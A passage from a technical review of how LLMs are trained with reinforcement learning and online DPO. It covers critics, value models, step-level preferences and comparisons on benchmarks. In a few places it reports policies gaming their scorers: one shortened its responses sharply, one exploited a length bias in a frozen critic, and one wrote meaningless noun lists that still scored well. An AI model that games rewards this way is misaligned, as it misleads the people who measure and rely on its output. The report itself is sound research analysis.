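$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha\, l}.$$

With $\alpha = 1.5$, the final reward keeps about half its weight at the first token regardless of response length, whereas with a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.95 it keeps almost none in a long response.

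Starting from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, VAPO scored 60.4 on AIME 2024, while ordinary PPO scored 5. VAPO also beat the published score of DAPO, a refined version of GRPO and the strongest baseline without a critic, by more than 10 points. The critic may not account for the whole gain, because VAPO used several of DAPO's improvements and added others, such as a next-token loss on correct solutions.

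Another way to improve a critic is to give it information the policy does not have. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, call this a privileged value function. Their critic takes as input the partial response together with a reference answer, or with the other responses to the same prompt and their rewards. This does not bias the update as long as the extra information does not depend on the token being evaluated, so the critic can use a fixed answer key but not the response's own final reward.

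A critic can judge a partial answer more easily if it has the solution. In Sudoku, for example, a critic with the solution only has to compare a half-filled grid against it, while an ordinary critic has to work out whether the grid can still be completed, which is most of the work of solving the puzzle.

Venkatraman and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen models with a privileged critic, an ordinary critic, and GRPO's group average in place of a critic. The ordinary critic did better than the group average on a mix of short reasoning puzzles, slightly worse at predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, and worse on Sudoku. The privileged critic had the highest final reward on all three. They plot these gains but don't give the numbers. The runs with critics used 16 more GPUs, which doubled the total on the short puzzles.

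They also propose TETHER, which mixes the two kinds of baseline:

$$b_t = (1-\rho)\, b^{\mathrm{LOO}} + \rho\, V(s_t),$$

where $b^{\mathrm{LOO}}$ is the average reward of the other responses in the group. The weight $\rho$ starts at 0 and moves towards whichever mixture best predicts recent rewards, so an untrained critic has little influence. TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks they tried. Against the group average, it won on the short puzzles and on formal proofs, drew on the program task and lost on Sudoku. A developer who is unsure of a critic could therefore add it to GRPO at limited risk, apart from the cost of running it.

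These experiments used $\lambda = 1$, so the critic served only to reduce noise. In another test on the short puzzles, a $\lambda$ of about 0.9999 raised rewards significantly with both kinds of critic. Earlier comparisons of only 0.95 and 1 could easily have missed this gain.

Hou and colleagues go furthest and drop the group altogether. Their method, single-rollout asynchronous optimisation (SAO), generates one response per prompt and trains on it immediately. Everything then depends on the critic, so they took several steps to improve it:

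- They trained it on a large set of responses before policy training.
- They updated it twice for every policy update.
- They froze its attention layers, whose gradients had made training unstable.
- They skipped over text from the environment, such as command output, when they calculated advantages, because the policy did not write it.

SAO also ignores any token whose probability has changed too much since the policy generated it. The GRPO baseline in the table uses the same rule. Without it, GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps. Both methods trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. The first four benchmarks are mathematics tests that allow Python, and SWE-Bench Verified consists of real software bugs.

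| Benchmark | SAO | GRPO with the same rule |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 97.3% | 93.5% |
| BeyondAIME | 74.8% | 70.8% |
| HMMT November 2025 | 88.3% | 84.0% |
| IMOAnswerBench | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 29.8% | 27.0% |

SAO and GRPO performed about equally at first, and SAO pulled ahead only after roughly 400 steps. Part of its lead may come from more varied prompts, since each batch of 128 responses covered 128 different prompts in SAO but only 16 in GRPO.

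In a further test that better isolates the critic's effect, Hou and colleagues kept one response per prompt but replaced the critic with the average of the last eight rewards on that prompt. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 97.3% to 79.8%. How well the critic was trained also mattered. Accuracy was 95.0% with one critic update per policy update and 90.6% when the attention layers were not frozen. The developers of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, used SAO to train it on agent tasks.

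None of these three papers trains a policy with online DPO. Like online DPO, GRPO treats all tokens of a response alike, so its deficit on long tasks suggests that online DPO would have one too. The deficit may differ in size, because GRPO learns from every response in a group and online DPO usually learns from two. Hou and colleagues caution that their conclusions may not carry over to smaller models, ordinary RLHF or shorter responses, the settings in which developers have mostly used online DPO.

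### Keeping a value model instead of a reward model

PPO learns its value function from a fixed reward model, so the value function adds no new information about what people prefer. Huang and colleagues conclude that a developer can skip the reward model and train a value model directly on the preference data. For this reason, their method, decoupled value policy optimisation (DVPO), uses a single frozen value model.

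The value model learns to predict a response's final rating at each token. It also takes samples of the policy's other answers as input, so a single network can adapt its estimates to different policies. During policy training, PPO's clipped update uses the value model's estimate for each token as that token's advantage.

The table shows results for two instruction-tuned models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts. Both benchmarks use LLM judges. The baselines learned from a reward model.

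| Method | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVPO | 39.2 | 42.6 | 24.7 | 27.4 |
| PPO | 36.3 | 35.0 | 19.4 | 19.6 |
| GRPO | 34.1 | 35.2 | 21.8 | 27.2 |
| DPO | 32.6 | 40.3 | 16.3 | 26.8 |

DVPO scored highest throughout, although it barely beat GRPO on AlpacaEval 2 with Mistral. When Huang and colleagues started from Llama 3 8B's base model instead, DVPO and PPO were almost level on Arena-Hard, at 11.8 and 11.7. On the preference test where PPO's critics did poorly, the frozen value model was correct 68.1% of the time for Llama and 64.5% for Mistral.

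The theory behind DVPO is less convincing than these scores. Huang and colleagues prove that training with a reward model and a critic gives nearly the same gradient as training with a value model, but the proof assumes that both sets of value estimates are already close to the truth. Accurate estimates are hard to get because the value of an unfinished answer depends on how well the current policy would finish it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that frozen estimates may fail if the policy or its task changes a lot, and suggest retraining the value model periodically.

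Li and colleagues turn the idea around in reward-free policy optimisation (RFPO), where a frozen critic takes over the job of the reward. They first train a policy and critic with PPO and a verifier, using about 560,000 labelled solutions. They then freeze the critic and continue training without the verifier. A solution $y$ of length $\ell$ gets the reward

$$\hat{r}(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } V(x,y) - b(\ell) > \tau, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

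where $V(x,y)$ is the critic's estimate at the last token, $b(\ell)$ corrects for a bias against long solutions, and $\tau$ is a threshold. They set both from 512 labelled solutions, on which the rule agreed with the verifier 93.4% of the time. The same critic also supplies the baseline for each token.

Both the length correction and the threshold are essential. When Li and colleagues used the critic's raw estimate as the reward, the policy's responses shrank by 73% within 100 steps. With the length correction but no threshold, accuracy on AIME 2026 peaked at 29.2%, above the 25.0% of PPO with a verifier, then declined as the policy exploited the remaining length bias. A critic used as the reward can be over-optimised like any other frozen scorer.

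With both in place, RFPO averaged 41.1% on four tests, and PPO with a verifier averaged 41.8%. The starting policy already scored 40.0%, so neither method had much room to outperform the other. All the runs used one 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics.

RFPO's more distinctive result came from training on unfinished solutions. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, about half the solutions in each batch never reached an answer, and the critic rewarded them anyway. Average validation accuracy was 47.6%, against 46.6% for PPO with a verifier under the same limit, and training took 19% fewer GPU-hours. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the policy solved more of its training problems, but validation accuracy fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

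A frozen critic of this kind could in principle rank two solutions in online DPO before either is complete, though Li and colleagues did not try this. Ranking them early would shorten generation, but the ranking would still apply to each partial solution as a whole.

Their experiments also suggest why critics got a bad reputation. With or without verifier labels, training failed when they made between 2 and 16 updates on each batch, but became stable when they made a single update on the whole batch. They conclude that large, noisy policy updates caused the instability, rather than the critic itself.

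### Step-level preference losses

DPO can also assign credit within a response if the preference pairs are smaller. Let $s$ be the first six steps of the failed solution, $a_l$ the faulty seventh step and $a_w$ a correct seventh step. The loss on this pair is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_w \mid x, s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_w \mid x, s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_l \mid x, s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_l \mid x, s)}\right).$$

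This is the ordinary DPO loss with the partial solution included in the prompt. It no longer penalizes the six sound steps, and the value of the partial solution cancels just as the value of a prompt does. Truong and colleagues' full method for agents includes such comparisons.

Steps are hard to label because an ordinary reward model scores only finished responses. To label one step as better than another, something else has to estimate which leads to more reward. The table lists ways to do this.

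| Source of credit | What it requires |
|---|---|
| People | A judgement on every step |
| Process reward model | Step labels for training, and another network to run |
| Continuations from each step | A checkable answer and many extra samples |
| Implicit reward of each token | Labels on whole responses |
| Turn-level judge with hidden information | Ranked whole attempts, the hidden information, and another network to run |

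Singh, Dahiya and Goyal (2026) note in *CATPO*, in their survey of earlier work, that human step labels are expensive. Systems such as Math-Shepherd avoid them by sampling continuations from intermediate steps and using the results to train a process reward model, which scores each step. PRIME instead derives token-level rewards from log-ratios like those in DPO's implicit reward, so it needs no step labels.

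Sampling continuations can also locate the error directly. Kazemnejad and colleagues cite two 2024 methods, by Hwang et al. and Setlur et al., that find key mistakes this way and use them in DPO. In the ten-step example, a binary search would test at most four points. Eight continuations from each would add at most 32 samples, and the chance that all eight fail from a point before the error is below 0.1%. The search is less reliable when a mistake only lowers the chance of success, say from 60% to 40%.

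Tree sampling produces the comparisons during generation. The policy writes several versions of each step and continues from each of them, so sibling steps share the same beginning. The value of a step is the average reward of the answers that continue from it. CATPO, a method by Singh and colleagues, uses such trees with a policy gradient instead of a preference loss. If every answer in a tree is wrong, CATPO has the policy criticise the failed step and write corrected continuations.

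With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, CATPO averaged 37.5% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 35.6% for an earlier tree method and 32.7% for GRPO. Much of the gain over GRPO may come from extra sampling. With CATPO's settings, a full tree has 584 segments of up to 384 tokens, about 24 times as much text as GRPO's eight responses of up to 1,152 tokens.

For agents, SWEET-RL trains a separate model to judge individual turns. According to Venkatraman and colleagues, this model learns from ranked pairs of whole attempts, with access to information the policy lacks, and is then used to build turn-level preference pairs for DPO. The policy still trains with DPO's simple loss and without a critic alongside it. But the developer again has to train a model that evaluates parts of a response, which dropping the value function was meant to avoid.

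## With the same reward model, how does online DPO compare with PPO, GRPO and offline DPO?

With the same scorer, online DPO and GRPO reach similar results, and in the most complete comparison both beat offline DPO by a wide margin. There is less evidence comparing online DPO with PPO under the same reward model. The most direct test favours online DPO, but it used very small models and artificial tasks. Offline DPO has also won some recent comparisons, so sampling new responses during training does not guarantee a better policy.

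### What a fair comparison requires

In a fair test, every method has the same starting policy, reward model and budget, and the results are evaluated by a judge not used in training. *DDO-RM* (2026), which proposes another way to train against a reward model, sets similar conditions for a comparison with PPO: the same reward model and prompts, and a matched amount of generation.

An equal budget can mean equal samples or equal compute. If online DPO and GRPO both generate eight responses per prompt, GRPO uses about twice as much compute because it trains on all eight. With equal compute, online DPO could process about twice as many prompts. Offline DPO is harder to match because it never trains on responses from the improving policy. The closest equivalent is to train it on responses from the starting model, labeled by the same reward model.

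### Online DPO, GRPO and offline DPO under one scorer

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, came closest to this standard. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on open-ended requests and mathematics. For the open-ended requests, they used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and scored the responses with a public reward model, Athene-RM-8B. For mathematics, a verifier compared final answers with known solutions.

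They compared offline and fully online DPO with semi-online versions that refreshed the copy of the policy used to generate responses every 5, 10 or 100 updates. The same scorer labelled the responses in every run, so the comparison with offline DPO mainly measures the effect of fresh responses. They tested GRPO only with fresh responses and did not test PPO.

The table shows the results on open-ended prompts. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates, and "GPT-4" is the version from November 2023.

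| Method | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 updates | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
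| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

The paper's own table appears to swap the two middle columns. The order here is based on the format of the error margins and on a second table that repeats some of the GPT-4o scores. The paper's summary figures seem to contain the same mistake, putting online DPO's relative gain over offline DPO at 56.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and 45.6% on Arena-Hard. The corrected columns give about 58% and 44%.

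Online DPO beat offline DPO by a wide margin on every measure, but whether it beat GRPO depends on the judge. On Arena-Hard, online DPO scored 5.1 points higher than GRPO with GPT-4 as the judge, but 3.9 points lower with GPT-4o. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap in either case, so the disagreement is probably not just noise.

The judges were independent of the training scorer, Athene, but Lanchantin and colleagues used Athene to choose checkpoints, keeping the one with the highest length-adjusted score on held-out prompts. This treats all the methods alike, but it could miss a decline in quality that Athene's scores don't reflect.

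On mathematics, the online and semi-online methods were even closer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three sets of problems.

| Method | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
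| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

The differences between online DPO and GRPO are all less than one point, which is smaller than the paper's standard errors for these two methods (1.2 to 1.3 points on Math500 and about 5 on AMC23). These errors come from sampling 50 solutions to each problem, not from repeating the training, so the real uncertainty is larger. GRPO used eight responses per prompt, which worked better than four (55.7% on Math500) or twelve (57.6%).

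The formulas help explain why the two methods did equally well. In the mathematics runs, online DPO's reference model was updated whenever the generating copy was. In the fully online run, the reference model therefore matched the policy before every update, so the implicit margin was always zero and every pair had the same weight. If rewards are 0 or 1, online DPO's average update on any one prompt then points in the same direction as GRPO's, apart from GRPO's small KL penalty. The methods then differ mainly in how they weight prompts. With eight responses per prompt, the paper's version of GRPO gives a prompt with four correct responses 2.3 times the weight of a prompt with one, while online DPO weights both equally.

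Lanchantin and colleagues also tried to use more of the responses that online DPO discards. They paired every correct response with every incorrect one and averaged the losses, and in another test they added GRPO's loss to this average. Neither change made a substantial difference.

### Response length, entropy and stable settings

The mathematics runs needed a moving reference model. With a fixed one, online DPO's responses could become extremely short, and validation reward fell as they shortened. Early in training, the model's shorter answers were more likely to be correct, and in an unstable run the model shortened its answers too much. With a moving reference model, response length rose gradually.

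On open-ended prompts, where the reference model stayed fixed, responses grew longer because the Athene reward model gives longer responses higher scores. Lanchantin and colleagues dealt with this only when they chose checkpoints, and suggest a length penalty or a less biased reward model as alternatives.

Entropy fell sharply in all the mathematics runs except offline DPO. The offline DPO measurement used responses from the unchanged starting model, so it does not show that training was stable. Adding an entropy bonus to the loss did not reliably prevent the fall. A next-token loss on the chosen responses did not help either, probably because those responses were losing little probability without it.

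DPO training also diverged suddenly and often, which counts against the idea that removing the critic makes training stable. A larger epsilon in the Adam optimiser helped. Adam divides each gradient by a measure of its recent size plus epsilon, a small constant. A steady gradient of $10^{-6}$ produces almost a full-sized step with the usual epsilon of $10^{-8}$, but only about 1% of that step with $10^{-4}$, so the weights move less when there is little to learn.

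The settings for fully online DPO differed between the two tasks.

| Setting | Mathematics | Open-ended prompts |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Learning rate | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
| Adam epsilon | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-8}$ |
| Gradient clipping | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Reference model | Moves with the policy | Fixed |
| Batch size | 64 | 32 |
| Maximum length in tokens | 2,048 | 1,024 |

Refreshing every 100 updates worked on mathematics but was too unstable on open-ended prompts, where 32 updates were enough to cover the whole set of prompts.

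The scorer limited what the policy learned. Online DPO on open-ended prompts alone lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%, even though the model scored 62.8% on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4o as the judge, compared with 43.5% for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained on both math and open-ended prompts, using the verifier for math and Athene for the rest, the model scored 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval 2.

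### Online DPO and PPO under one reward model

*D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) compared PPO with the DPO loss on fresh pairs, using the same static reward model for both. The reward model and offline DPO were each trained on 50,000 preference pairs. The policies were OPT models, an older Meta family, with 125 million parameters for most tasks and 1.3 billion for mathematics.

An exact formula defined the true reward for each task, so the final comparison did not need a judge. Higher values are better in every row.

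| Task | What the true reward measures | Offline DPO | PPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique Nouns | Different nouns in 50 tokens | 12 | 24.9 | 33.2 |
| Word Collector | How many of 30 set words appear | 6.9 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Contrastive Distillation | Log-probability under a larger model minus that under a smaller one | 0.08 | −0.20 | 0.22 |
| Math Expressions | Closeness to the correct worked solution | −17.1 | −13.2 | −3.5 |

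Online DPO did best on all four tasks. PPO beat offline DPO on nouns and mathematics but lost to it on the other two. These results are measured with the true reward, so online DPO didn't win merely by getting a higher score from the reward model.

The result is still weak evidence about chatbots. A policy can do well at Unique Nouns by writing a meaningless list, as one of the paper's examples does. The table also gives no error margins and reports rewards only at the end of training, so it doesn't show whether PPO had reached a higher reward earlier. In the online DPO runs, the reward model's accuracy on new responses fell close to 50% on some tasks, so the final rewards may partly reflect how each method performed with an unreliable reward model.

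Results from other experiments are mixed. In Guo and colleagues' control run, online DPO beat reinforcement learning with the same reward model, but they did not report the margin. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that PPO did better on summarisation when every response was fresh, while online DPO did better in their chatbot comparison, under different KL settings. Online DPO can therefore compete with PPO on short responses, but none of these experiments shows how the two compare on long reasoning.

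### Updating the scorer during training

Singhal and colleagues' method, D2PO, keeps the reward model accurate by retraining it during policy training. The reward model labels most of the fresh pairs. At regular intervals, D2PO gets true labels for some pairs, usually those whose two responses have the closest scores, and trains both the reward model and the policy on those labels. In the artificial tasks, D2PO started with 1,600 labelled pairs and collected another 1,000 to 4,000 during training.

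The updated reward model stayed more accurate than the static one. With the same number of true labels, D2PO reached higher rewards on Word Collector and Contrastive Distillation than online DPO trained only on true labels, and it reached the maximum sooner on Unique Nouns. It showed no clear benefit on mathematics. In one comparison, D2PO reached a reward of about 35 with 100 new labels, while training only on true labels took 300. The paper attributes this result to Word Collector, but the maximum reward there is 30, so the result is probably from Unique Nouns.

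A separate scorer was also more reliable than the policy's own implicit reward. When the policy labelled the pairs itself, training failed to converge on the nouns and mathematics tasks and did poorly on Word Collector, though this approach gave the best result on Contrastive Distillation.

Singhal and colleagues then trained Llama 2 7B on UltraFeedback prompts. With 500 labels from GPT-4, which cost $60 per run, D2PO got higher ratings than the other methods. But the ranking on AlpacaEval 2 was inconsistent, so the gain may have been specific to the scorer that supplied the labels.

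### PPO and offline DPO on the same preference data

Ivison and colleagues compared PPO and offline DPO at a more realistic scale. They started from Tulu 2 13B, an open chat model, and used five preference datasets. For offline DPO, they trained the model directly on each dataset. For PPO, they used a reward model trained on the same pairs. They tested the resulting policies on 11 benchmarks.

PPO had a higher overall average than offline DPO with all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. The mean difference of 0.7 points was small but statistically significant. PPO did better in coding (by 2.9 points) and reasoning (1.3), but worse in truthfulness (2.5). Its average advantage of 2.3 points in safety came almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where offline DPO made the model much less safe. With the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores differed by less than a point.

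The two methods used the same labels but different amounts of compute, and only PPO learned from fresh responses. The experiment had no online DPO run, so it cannot separate the benefit of those responses from that of a critic.

With Llama 3 8B, PPO averaged 64.9 and offline DPO averaged 64.1. PPO's average rose to 65.8 with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. One sentence in the paper describes DPO as the better method in this experiment, but PPO scores higher in the results table.

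Ivison and colleagues also tested how much a better reward model improved the final policy. They trained reward models at two sizes, on UltraFeedback alone or on a mixture of datasets. RewardBench measures how often a reward model ranks labelled pairs correctly. The best-of-16 column shows how much the starting model improved when the reward model picked the best of 16 responses. The last three columns show results after PPO training on UltraFeedback prompts.

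| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 gain | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 7.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 9.5 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

The reward model with the best RewardBench score produced the policy with the lowest average. The larger UltraFeedback model nearly doubled the best-of-16 gain but raised the trained policy's average by only 0.6 points, mostly from mathematics. It helped more when the training prompts matched the test. With prompts from the GSM8K training set, PPO with a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised accuracy from 46% to 62%.

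A developer should therefore judge a reward model by both its accuracy on labelled pairs and the policy trained with it. The exact gains may differ with online DPO, since these experiments used only PPO.

### When does online training beat offline training?

In Hugging Face's summarisation tests, with GPT-4 as judge, online DPO's win rate was 12.0 percentage points higher than offline DPO's at 1 billion parameters, 22.9 points higher at 2.8 billion and 9.5 points higher at 6.9 billion. The starting models' win rates were 21.0%, 27.0% and 31.6%, respectively.

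GPT-4, the judge, was independent of the reward model. However, Hugging Face describes the experiments as a check that its implementation works, and it gives full settings only for the online runs. The judge also affects the apparent benefit of a larger model. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the online policies' win rates were 62.6% at 1 billion parameters and 74.2% at 6.9 billion, a gap of 12 points, compared with 25 points when GPT-4 judged.

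*CroCo* (2026) found the opposite. It trained EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, with online and offline DPO, scored the responses with the same Skywork reward model, and tested the policies on Danish tasks. Online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model throughout training and did worse than offline DPO.

The paper's explanation is that online training amplified the reward model's biases. That is possible, but exploiting those biases would normally change the policy's behaviour. A flat result could also mean that the online run learned too little, for example because of its learning rate or $\beta$.

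*SAGA* (2026) also reports better results from offline training, in this case for generating Icelandic text with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Its offline DPO variant scored 0.768, while GRPO scored 0.623 and took an estimated 25 times as long. But the same grammar parser supplied both the training reward and the final score, so the test does not show whether readers would prefer the offline variant's text.

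The policy's initial ability can matter too. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared an online version of GRPO with offline methods on GSM8K. At 0.5 billion parameters, GRPO scored 32.5%, slightly below the best offline methods, and cost 46 times as much. At 1.5 billion, it scored 58.0%, compared with 54.4% for supervised fine-tuning and 49.8% for ordinary offline DPO.

The paper suggests that the larger model produced enough correct answers to learn from. Online DPO with a verifier would also depend on the model producing enough correct answers. Of 20 DPO variants that changed the offline loss, each run with five random seeds, none was significantly better than the original.

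### What do published training recipes use?

Some recent recipes use reinforcement learning first and then online DPO. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a family of open models from Mistral with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The instruction-following versions go through supervised fine-tuning and then online DPO. The reasoning versions go through supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO, then online DPO.

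In the reasoning recipe, GRPO trains the model on mathematics, code and other tasks with responses of up to 80,000 tokens. Online DPO then improves the model's conversational style. The developers remove the reasoning, which can be long, before the reward model compares the answers.

Their reward model takes two responses and predicts the probability $p$ that the first is better. Ministral's loss uses this probability instead of a fixed winner:

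$$-p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m),$$

where $m$ is the first response's implicit reward minus the second's. The resulting weight towards the first response, $\beta\,[p-\sigma(m)]$, has the same form as in RPO with the backward KL distance, so near-ties have little effect. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is 0.005 at the first step if $p$ is 55%, but 0.045 if $p$ is 95%.

Mistral's developers also calibrate the reward model's probabilities and automatically mark any response that gets stuck in a loop as the loser. They report that online training aligned the models with human preferences significantly better than supervised fine-tuning or offline training, but give no figures for this claim.

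*Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar final stage for a model that handles images and text. That stage also uses a pairwise reward model and weights the loss by predicted probabilities.

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a training recipe for two open models from a Swiss research project. Both models go through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards before DPO. For DPO, the 8-billion-parameter model uses online pairs, while the 70-billion-parameter model uses both offline and online pairs.

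These examples do not show how common online DPO is across the industry, and other developers use methods with critics, as in GLM-5.2. For reinforcement learning without a critic, *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends starting with plain GRPO and changing it only to address specific problems.

### What does online DPO offer over RLOO and GRPO?

Online DPO has no clear advantage in final quality over RLOO or GRPO. Lanchantin and colleagues' results support this, and He and colleagues found similar win rates for online DPO and RLOO. Noukhovitch and colleagues' online DPO run beat RLOO by 2.2 points on GSM8K, but that is a small lead from one comparison.

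RLOO and GRPO usually perform similarly too. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) trained models to locate items on a computer screen, and RLOO averaged 65.7% while GRPO averaged 65.3%. *What Broke & Why* describes the expected effect of RLOO as "slightly cleaner, not different in kind."

A critic does not always make much difference either. *AgentArk* (2026) trained policies with PPO and GRPO against the same frozen process reward model. PPO scored higher in most settings on GSM8K and a set of medical questions, but by less than 0.7 points.

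The case for online DPO is therefore mostly practical. It works directly with a scorer that only compares two responses. GRPO could use such a scorer by counting each response's wins against the rest of its group, but that takes many more comparisons. Developers with a verifier or a reliable scalar reward model gain little from this advantage.

Online DPO's policy updates also take less compute, but GRPO gets more training examples from the same generated text, so it may make better use of responses that take a lot of compute to generate.

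The DPO loss can also train on both fresh and old pairs, as in the larger Apertus model, and can work when the weights used for generation are refreshed infrequently. On mathematics, a refresh every 100 updates with 64 prompts per batch would let the generating GPUs process 6,400 prompts between refreshes. Lanchantin and colleagues did not test GRPO with such delays, so their results do not show how much of this flexibility is unique to DPO.
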